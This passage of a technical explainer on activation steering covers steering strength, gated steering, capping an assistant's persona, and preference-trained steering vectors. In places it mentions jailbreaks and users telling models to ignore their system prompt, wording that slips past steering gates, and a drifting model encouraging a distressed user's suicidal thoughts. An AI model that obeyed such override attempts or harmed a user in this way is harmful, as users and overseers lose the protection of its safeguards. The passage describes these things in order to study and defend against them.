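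Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt. They produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to make these behaviours easier to steer. Braun argues that they are hard to steer because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction, so no fixed vector can fit them well.

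Both checks take seconds. The agreement check needs paired examples, but a developer with only unpaired examples, the kind LinEAS was designed for, can still check separation.

### One strength for every situation

Most deployers have to choose one steering strength using held-out examples and then keep it, whatever users type. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under this restriction in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. The benchmark covers six models, eight behaviours and four ways of finding a steering vector, including CAA and ITI, which is closely related to the ITI-C method described earlier.

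Some steering vectors failed on ordinary questions. On a test of hallucination (inventing facts), unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the right answer 58% of the time. CAA raised this to 84% and ITI to 88%, but two methods based on principal components, which use the direction of greatest variation, lowered it to 28%.

The researchers then changed the context of the questions but kept their meaning. The table shows how CAA affected refusals, measured as the average probability of the desired answer.

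| Model | Unsteered | CAA | Role text added | Template changed | Question encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Role text and new templates changed the results by a few points in either direction, except for an 11-point rise on the larger Llama. Encoding the questions lowered every score to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Small models may be unable to read encoded text, in which case the drop is weak evidence about steering. Testing the unsteered models on the same encoded questions would show whether the drop comes from the encoding or from a failure of steering.

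Ding and colleagues converted the results into pass-or-fail verdicts on control, preservation of other abilities, and robustness. They did this for refusal with CAA and ITI on these four models, eight combinations in all. None passed on control, only the four CAA combinations passed on preserving other abilities, and one combination passed on robustness.

The only pass on robustness, by Gemma-7B with CAA, is less impressive than it looks because its steered score was lower to begin with. The benchmark divides the worst score under stress by the ordinary score. Both Gemma-7B and the larger Llama fell to 0.48 under stress, but Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 and passed with a ratio of 0.83, while Llama fell from 0.75 and failed with 0.64.

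The failures on control also depend on cut-offs that the researchers set, and a method has to meet several of them at once. They chose each steering strength for the greatest effect on clean questions, without regard to side effects, which made it harder for the methods to preserve other abilities. A careful deployer would choose a weaker setting. The benchmark is therefore a rather harsh test of fixed vectors on older models, and it doesn't cover LinEAS or any method that varies its strength.

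### Why too much steering ruins the text

The right strength is hard to find because the effect of steering on a given word can reverse as the strength changes. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which every token belongs to one concept.

For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. In the simplified model, a difference-in-means vector with strength λ changes the probability of the token from p(z) to

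$$p_\lambda(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\lambda M(z)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\lambda M(u)}}$$

Suppose a developer steers towards joy, and only three words can come next. "The" has a probability of 90% and an M of 0, "happy" has 9% and an M of 2, and "joy" has 1% and an M of 3. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Steering strength | "the" | "happy" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
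| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

At a steering strength of 0.1, a reader would notice no change. At 1, the text becomes more cheerful but keeps its ordinary words. At 4, the model writes "joy" six times out of seven, whether or not it fits the sentence. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. A useful range of strengths lies between those peaks.

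They also calculate the damage. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rises at first with the square of the strength:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda^2\;\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

The bar denotes an average over contexts. In the example, increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in cheerful words, from 2 to 4.5 percentage points, while the damage grows about fourfold, from 0.002 to 0.009. A little steering therefore does little damage, but each further step adds more damage than the last.

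Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering always makes a model worse overall at predicting its training text, which is their measure of performance. But if that text includes insults, a model steered away from insults should predict them less well, so some of this loss is what the developer wanted.

Transformers rescale their activations before computing the output, so a very large steering vector outweighs everything else and the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. When the researchers steered towards mathematics at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The collapse in MMLU scores after adding CAA vectors at every layer looks like a milder case of the same effect.

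Tests on eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters, mostly matched the theory. The bumps and the U-shaped loss around zero both appeared. The concept's presence usually rose along an S-shaped curve, although sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent before the concept was clearly present.

The theory suggests that deployers first find the strength at which the text collapses, then search below it for the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy within a fixed limit. It also implies that no single strength is best, because each bump peaks at a strength that depends on the prompt.

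### Keeping a long conversation coherent

A fault that is barely noticeable in one answer can build up over a conversation, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed steering vector with two methods that change only some tokens. They used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. Each vector came from 50 training scenarios or prompts.

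Both selective methods project a token's activations h onto the steering direction v, a vector of length 1, to get a number ρ. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies a boundary m. If ρ is at or above m, the token stays as it is. Below m, one method moves the token to a fixed target value s, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

$$h'=h+(s-\rho)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v$$

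With a boundary of 2, a target of 5 and α at 1, a token at −1 moves to 5 under both methods. A token at 1.8 moves to 5 under the target method but only to 2.2 under the mirror method. A token at 3 doesn't move under either method, whereas a fixed vector would move all three tokens by the same amount.

In single answers, the three methods did about equally well on Llama. Honesty scores rose to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. The researchers had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence, which partly explains the good coherence scores.

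In longer conversations, ten turns with a simulated user in distress, coherence declined under the fixed vector but held up under the selective methods. The model repeated itself most under the fixed vector, both within and across turns, and least under the mirror method. On MMLU and two tests of chat quality, the fixed vector worsened performance even at its best setting, while the mirror method preserved the model's abilities best.

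The honesty vector also worked in situations far from its training examples, and these results are some of the best evidence that steering can hold on new inputs. On MASK, which tests whether a model lies when told to, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. In a game where two hidden impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method.

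The vector worked even after the model's weights had changed. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama's MASK score to 46.2%, and the vector taken from the original model raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. These are averages, so some individual answers could have become less honest, but they suggest that steering can still work when the setting changes. Honesty may be one of the behaviours that these large models represent along a fairly straight direction.

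### Steering only where it is needed

Steering a model towards one trait can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even when the trait has nothing to do with safety. Herbster and colleagues give this and other unintended effects as a reason to steer selectively. Conditional steering limits the problem by leaving most inputs unsteered.

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the per-token gate mentioned earlier, works on top of an existing steering method. Besides the usual source and target sets, the developer needs a control set of examples that should stay unchanged. In the toxicity tests, each of the three sets had 32 sentences. At every steered layer, a small classifier learns to tell source activations from control activations. Its output g, between 0 and 1, then mixes each token's original activations t with the steered ones T(t), as the strength does in Activation Transport:

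$$t'=(1-g(t))\,t+g(t)\,T(t),\qquad g(t)=\sigma(\theta^\top t+b)$$

Under full steering, the map 2z + 2 from the earlier example would change a neuron's value from 3 to 8. With the gate at 0.9, the value becomes 7.5, and with the gate at 0.05, it becomes 3.25.

A few dozen sentences are too few to train a classifier with thousands of inputs, so the program first compresses the activations to five numbers. On Gemma2-2B, running the gate takes 4,610 arithmetic operations per token and layer, far fewer than the layer itself takes.

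Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the condition into the steering itself. Their method replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different push for every input:

$$h'=h+\lambda\Delta h$$

The technique uses a matrix Δ that makes the push Δh on an activation h close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. It relies on directions in which harmless activations don't vary, called a null space. Suppose harmless prompts give the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a harmful one gives (1, 3). The second number is always zero for harmless prompts, so the push can depend on that number alone. Multiplying r by the second number and dividing by 3 gives no push for the harmless prompts and exactly r for the harmful one.

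A new harmless prompt that gives (1, 0.3) would get a tenth of the push. Real prompts vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the protection is approximate. According to Sheng and colleagues, AlphaSteer makes models refuse more jailbreaks than earlier steering methods do, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. But it has to learn many more numbers than LinEAS. For activations the size of Gemma2-2B's, Δ has about 5.3 million entries per layer, while LinEAS fits 4,608 numbers.

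Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared these methods on prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. The comparison included CAST, which switches steering on or off according to a threshold, and MERA, which scales steering by the distance from a classifier's boundary. Each figure is the lowest percentage of toxic responses that a method reached while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and the MMLU score fell by no more than 3% of its original value.

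| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The gate improved both steering methods on all three models, mainly by allowing stronger steering. At a strength of 1, adding the gate preserved the models' abilities but let slightly more toxic text through, as expected, because it sometimes reduces the steering. The researchers could then increase the strength because harmless tokens were mostly unaffected. LinEAS with DSAS still lowered MMLU scores by between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

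DSAS's lead over its rivals is less certain than the table suggests. Its developers ran all the tests and picked each steering strength by its results on the test prompts. The methods had little data to learn from, which put AlphaSteer's large matrix at a disadvantage. On Qwen-7B, CAST came within 1.3 points of the best figure in the table without lowering MMLU, while CAA with DSAS lowered it by 1.2 points. Perplexity and MMLU don't measure refusals, so the comparison can't show how well the gate protects other safeguards.

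The researchers steered a language model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for harmful content, and then gave it the opening of a fairy tale. With plain CAA, the model continued with a sentence about creating an instance of a "User" class, as if it were writing computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story with an old man and his many children.

On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gate turned steering on as intended and the continuations no longer mentioned bananas, but the one steered with CAA was nonsense about numbered files. The target examples were all polite refusals, yet none of the printed continuations refused. Steering can therefore produce bad text even when a gate applies it only in the right places.

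The same approach works on pictures, though less precisely. When CAA alone steered an image model to blur bananas, it blurred every picture. Adding DSAS mostly spared the pictures without bananas, but in pictures with bananas, the steering usually blurred the whole scene and not just the fruit.

### A floor under the assistant's character

Another form of conditional steering keeps a chatbot in its usual role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the activations of the model's default assistant. The difference is a direction from role-playing towards the helpful assistant.

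Long conversations can move a model along this direction. Coding questions and requests for practical instructions kept the models near their default, while emotionally charged conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

The remedy is activation capping, which sets a floor τ under the projection onto the axis v, again a vector of length 1:

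$$h'=h+\max(\tau-\langle h,v\rangle,\,0)\,v$$

If the floor is 5, a projection of 7 stays at 7 and a projection of 3 rises to 5. Capping raises a projection only as far as the floor, so it avoids the excessive steering strengths that ruin text. Lu and colleagues report that it made harmful or bizarre answers rarer without reducing the models' abilities, and that it also helped against jailbreaks that give the model a new persona. But a floor also limits legitimate role-play, such as when a novelist asks a chatbot to speak as a bitter ghost, because playing that character moves the model in the direction that capping restricts.

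### When the condition misfires

A gate that turns steering on can fail to do so when it should, and the user then gets the unsteered model. If the gate detects 95% of harmful prompts and steering prevents 70% of the unsafe answers to those, together they prevent 66.5% of unsafe answers. A user can also avoid steering altogether by finding wording that the gate doesn't detect.

Steering can also act when it shouldn't. A false alarm usually does less harm than one from an output filter, because it disturbs some of the text instead of blocking the whole answer, but the harm can still add up. In the experiments of Herbster and colleagues, steering Llama for honesty with the target method lowered its general abilities. Tokens from prompts unrelated to lying had activations below or close to the honesty boundary, so the method moved many of them all the way to the target. The mirror method used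 the same boundary and did much less harm, probably because it barely moves activations that are only just on the wrong side.

DSAS fails more gradually. A classifier that can't separate the two sets tends to give values near 0.5 for everything, so the method becomes ordinary steering at reduced strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this as both a drawback and an advantage, since the gate no longer helps but the result is no worse than steering without one. A developer can also leave out layers where the classifier does badly, as the researchers did in the banana test by steering only layers where its accuracy was above 75%.

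The clearest case of a badly set condition is capping in languages other than English. Lu and colleagues set their floor at the 25th percentile of projections from English calibration text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3-32B's default assistant lies on the English axis in 31 languages. The average default activation was above the floor only in English, so in the other 30 languages the cap would push the model even when it was answering an ordinary question normally. The push would generally be larger for languages with less text on the web.

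Yoo and colleagues measured positions but didn't apply the cap, so their results don't show how much the answers would suffer. The extra push is towards the helpful assistant, so it might do little harm or even some good. Yoo and colleagues suggest that each language may need its own threshold, which would require calibration text in every language a deployer wants to support.

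## Whether the limit lies in the activations or in the training signal

A gate can control when steering acts, but it doesn't explain why steering often achieves less than training. Activations may be a poor place to intervene, in which case a developer who needs strong control should train the weights. Or the examples may carry too little information about what she wants, in which case she should keep steering and improve them.

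The toxicity tests can't separate these explanations, because the trained LoRA differed from LinEAS in both where it acted and what it learned from.

### What two piles of sentences leave open

Suppose a model had one activation for insults, one for informality and one for length. Toxic sentences average 4, 3 and 8 on these, and clean ones average 0, 1 and 20. The difference in means is (−4, −2, +12), so steering with it removes insults but also makes the text more formal and much longer.

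LinEAS has the same problem, because its loss adds up the gaps in all neurons. If the two sets have equal spreads, closing the gap in length reduces the loss by 144, while closing the gap in insults reduces it by only 16. Nothing in the two sets shows which difference the developer cares about. More sentences of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only make the estimates of the unwanted differences more precise.

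A preference pair on the same prompt can hold the other properties constant. If somebody asks when a shop closes, the answers "Five, you idiot" and "Five, my friend" are equally short and about equally informal. Their activations might be (4, 3, 3) and (0, 3, 3), and subtracting the first from the second gives (−4, 0, 0).

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) takes this further with pairs that differ in a single word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The captions for LinEAS's image styles also differed mainly in the name of the style, which may be one reason 32 were enough. The toxic and clean comments, by contrast, were written by different people on different topics.

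### A planted confound

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such accidental differences matter by introducing one deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a concept into its answers, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

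A steering vector made from averages scored 0.565 out of 2 with the natural mix of examples and 0.306 with a skewed mix. The skewed vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.85, so it largely represented the topic. When the researchers removed that direction, the score rose to 0.583. The place and method of intervention were the same each time, so poor examples alone had cut the score by almost half. Few real datasets are as skewed as this one, though.

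Deleting the topic direction required topic labels, which a developer rarely has. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which uses examples of other concepts instead. It computes

$$A = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N} S_c$$

where S_t measures how widely the target concept's activations scatter in each direction, S_c does the same for each other concept c in the set N, and r is a weight. CCS keeps the directions in which A is largest and removes everything else from the difference in means. If toxic text has a scatter of 16 for insults and 9 for length, and the other concepts average 1 and 12, then with r at 1 the results are 15 and −3. A version that keeps one direction would keep insults and drop length.

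CCS scored 0.543 with the skewed examples. In the main AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84, while a plain difference in means and Lin-AcT each scored 0.48 and prompting scored 1.03. On the same model, CCS beat prompting in tests of emotion, personality and truthfulness. It needs labelled examples of several other concepts, but no preference pairs.

A steering vector computed by contrasting good and bad answers can also capture the wrong property. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory items, nearly every correct answer was "contradiction" and nearly every wrong one was "entailment", so the vector mostly captured a preference for one label rather than better reasoning.

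Good results with one steering vector don't show that it is the only correct direction. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), two nearly perpendicular vectors imitated authors' styles about equally well. Their side effects could still differ, and a style score wouldn't measure the difference.

### Training a steering vector on preferences

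Wu, Yu and colleagues, the group behind AxBench, responded to steering's poor results by changing the training target. Their May 2025 paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which can train a steering vector, a LoRA, or LoReFT, the small trained function that rewrites part of a layer's activations.

Each of the 72 pairs per concept has one instruction, x, and two answers. In one pair for the concept of online gambling, the instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The preferred answer, yᶜ, compares the houses to card games and slot machines in flowing prose, while the ordinary answer, y, just lists them. The two answers therefore share a subject but differ in format.

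RePS builds on BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), which Yuanpu Cao and colleagues published in 2024. BiPO applies the DPO loss to a steering vector and uses the unsteered model p as the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\beta\left[\log\frac{p_v(y^c\mid x)}{p(y^c\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_v(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here p_v is the steered model and α is the steering strength, sampled at random between −1 and 1 during training. A negative α swaps the winner and the loser, so reversing the vector should suppress the concept.

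Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO fails at drastic changes because it keeps the model close to the original. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −50 and the gambling answer −200. If training moves these to −55 and −165, the bracketed term in the loss is 40. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the loss is only 0.02, so further training can reduce it very little. But the steered model is still e¹¹⁰ times more likely to give the ordinary answer than the gambling answer.

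RePS drops the reference from the comparison. For adding a concept, it compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under steering:

$$\Delta^+=\frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x)$$

$$\beta^+=\max\big(\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y^c\mid x),\,1\big)$$

The unsteered model's only role now is to set the weight β⁺, which is larger when the steered answer is less natural. In the example, β⁺ is 150, so training pulls towards the gambling answer much harder than it pushes away from the ordinary one.

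For suppression, the ordinary answer becomes the winner:

$$\Delta^-=\frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p_0(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_0(y^c\mid x)$$

The weight β⁻ reverses the difference in β⁺ and is usually 1. In p₀, the program removes the part of the activations that already points along the steering vector w, as CASteer does to image patches at a strength of 1, instead of subtracting w itself.

The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), so one vector is trained for both tasks. For a LoRA or LoReFT, training uses negative strengths instead of this removal.

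### What RePS gained

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on instruction-following Gemma models. The table gives AxBench scores out of 2, averaged over two tasks for each of the smaller models. "Written answers" means training on the steered answers alone, with the usual language-modelling loss.

| What changes | Training target | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
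| Steering vector | BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Steering vector | written answers | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | written answers | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | written answers | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Training with RePS beat training on written answers in 16 of 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involved LoReFT. On the 2B model, a LoRA or LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting. On models of 9B and larger, prompting beat every other method.

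The gains from training on preferences are modest, especially on the larger models. On the 27B model, RePS narrowed the gap between the steering vector and prompting from 0.32 to 0.28. Repeated runs of the same setup differed by up to 0.05, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so this improvement could be chance.

Training the vector on written answers brought a bigger improvement than moving from that method to RePS. On the 9B model, a difference in means scored 0.24 in the original AxBench tests, a vector trained on written answers scored 0.68, and RePS raised this to 0.76. The vectors from the last two methods also pointed in similar directions. A difference in means is calculated by comparing activations, without measuring what the model then writes. That omission seems to matter more than whether the examples include a losing answer.

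The results are also evidence against the idea that activations are a poor place to intervene. With the same pairs and target, a single steering vector beat a LoRA on the three larger models. Wu and colleagues caution that a longer search for good settings might have improved the LoRA and LoReFT results.

### Suppression under attack

Prompting was again better at suppressing concepts in ordinary use, scoring 1.26 on the 27B model compared with 1.03 for the RePS vector. The RePS vector did better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt.

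Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules, such as avoiding emojis or Spanish. Under attack, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.43 on the 12B model and 0.28 on the 27B model, while the RePS vector scored 0.87 and 0.73. Prompting was weaker on the larger model, presumably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. A user can't cancel the steering vector by asking, because it isn't an instruction.

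In another attack, users filled the prompt with up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. On the 12B model, the vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after them. The vectors worked poorly for some rules, including those about the passive voice and the past tense. Emojis and Spanish are far easier to recognise than dangerous advice, so the tests provide little evidence about harmful content.

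### Features with better labels

The dispute over sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features, also raises the question of whether the limit lies in the activations or in the training signal. These networks train without labels, so someone must then work out what each feature means, and those in the main tests described here had about 131,000 features each. AxBench used feature descriptions written by language models, and steering with the features did badly.

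In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that many of the labels were at fault. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. After removing rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 feature-tag pairs per forum whose predictions best matched the real tags.

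On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. The autoencoders were ready-made, so only the information about which feature to use had changed.

The comparison favors the features, however, because AxBench sets the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose topics for which a good feature existed. Prompting also scored higher on their topics, which suggests the topics were easier. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. A similar attempt on Llama-3.1-8B didn't work well.

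Some of the printed answers show that a response can score high on a concept and still include irrelevant content. With the "China" feature turned up, a model asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, wrote a guide to Beijing. With the "Alcohol" feature turned up, it correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

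### Steering and fine-tuning as one family

The contrast between changing weights and changing activations is itself less sharp than it looks. In February 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, wrote both as changes to the same formula. Many parts of a language model multiply their input h by a weight matrix W and add a constant b. With an intervention of strength m, the output becomes

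$$(W+m\,\Delta W)\,h+(b+m\,\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both W and b. LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b. A developer can also write LinEAS's maps into W and b.

To compare side effects, Xu and colleagues take a prompt with two matching answers, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Their preference score is the log-odds between the two. Their utility score comes from the two probabilities added together, because a model that still works should find both answers reasonably likely:

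$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_{+}}{P_{-}},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_{+}+P_{-}}{1-P_{+}-P_{-}}$$

Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06, so preference is −1.1 and utility is −2.4. Mild steering might swap the probabilities, which raises preference to 1.1 and leaves utility unchanged. Stronger steering might change them to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference then rises to 2.2, but utility falls to −4.6 because the model writes something else more often. Utility is a rough measure, since that other text could be a good third answer.

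On two models, fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors produced curves with similar shapes. As m grew, preference rose in a straight line and then levelled off, while utility peaked near m = 0 and declined. The researchers suggest that training keeps activations within a familiar region, and that later layers process them poorly once an intervention pushes them out of it. Their equations fit the measured curves closely, but the preference equation has nine adjustable numbers, so the close fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

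Their comparison of methods is more informative, because it varies the place and the training target separately. These are AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B, where the unsteered model scored 0.50:

| Training target | One weight matrix | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, no training | – | – | 1.06 |
| Preferences, in BiPO's style | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Written answers | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
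| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT is the researchers' own training objective. It trains the model to keep both answers likely, and adds a penalty whenever the answer with the concept isn't more likely than the other by a set margin.

Changing the place moved the score by at most 0.10, while changing the target moved it by as much as 1.1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the steering vector was the best of the three forms with each of the last three targets. BiPO failed in every column, so preference pairs don't guarantee a good result.

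These scores are higher than those in the RePS tests, but the two sets aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues used only ten concepts with eight test instructions each, so small differences between cells mean little.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also finds little difference between training weights and training activations. Steering the output of each block of layers came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. However, the mathematical link between the two methods holds only for small changes, and training both together did better than either alone.

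In these experiments, the training signal explains more of steering's weakness than intervening on activations does. But AxBench tasks require the same change on every input, which suits a fixed vector. A LoRA still has the advantage when the right change depends on the context, because the change it makes, ΔWh, varies with the activation h.

### What better examples cost

Training a single steering vector on preference pairs involves most of the same procedure as preference training. The vector's main remaining advantage over a separate LoRA is its smaller size.

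The extra time and money depend on the kind of feedback. A language model can write the pairs for almost no money, and RePS takes five to eight minutes to train one concept, about as long as LinEAS took in the toxicity tests. Finding good settings takes longer. Wu and colleagues made 168 trial runs for each combination of method and target on the larger models, using three concepts. One machine would need 42 to 67 hours to train these one after another. A developer can reuse the settings for later concepts on the same model, so this is a reasonable amount of time to spend on hundreds of concepts but a lot for a single change of tone.

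Learning from a reward takes still more work. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, start with differences in means and refine the vector by reinforcement learning. Their model answers questions about images, and the rewards come from a toxicity classifier and a measure of how well the text fits the image. They report better protection against jailbreaks than with an earlier steering method. But their method has to score the model's answers during training and train another network to predict the rewards, which brings back much of the machinery that steering was supposed to avoid.

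The manufacturer with the old product manuals can therefore choose how long to train. Fitting Lin-AcT on unpaired text takes seconds, but if the manuals are all about pumps, the steering may also push new text towards pumps. Training on pairs of original and rewritten paragraphs takes a few minutes, but both paragraphs in a pair are about the same pump, so the difference between them has much more to do with tone.
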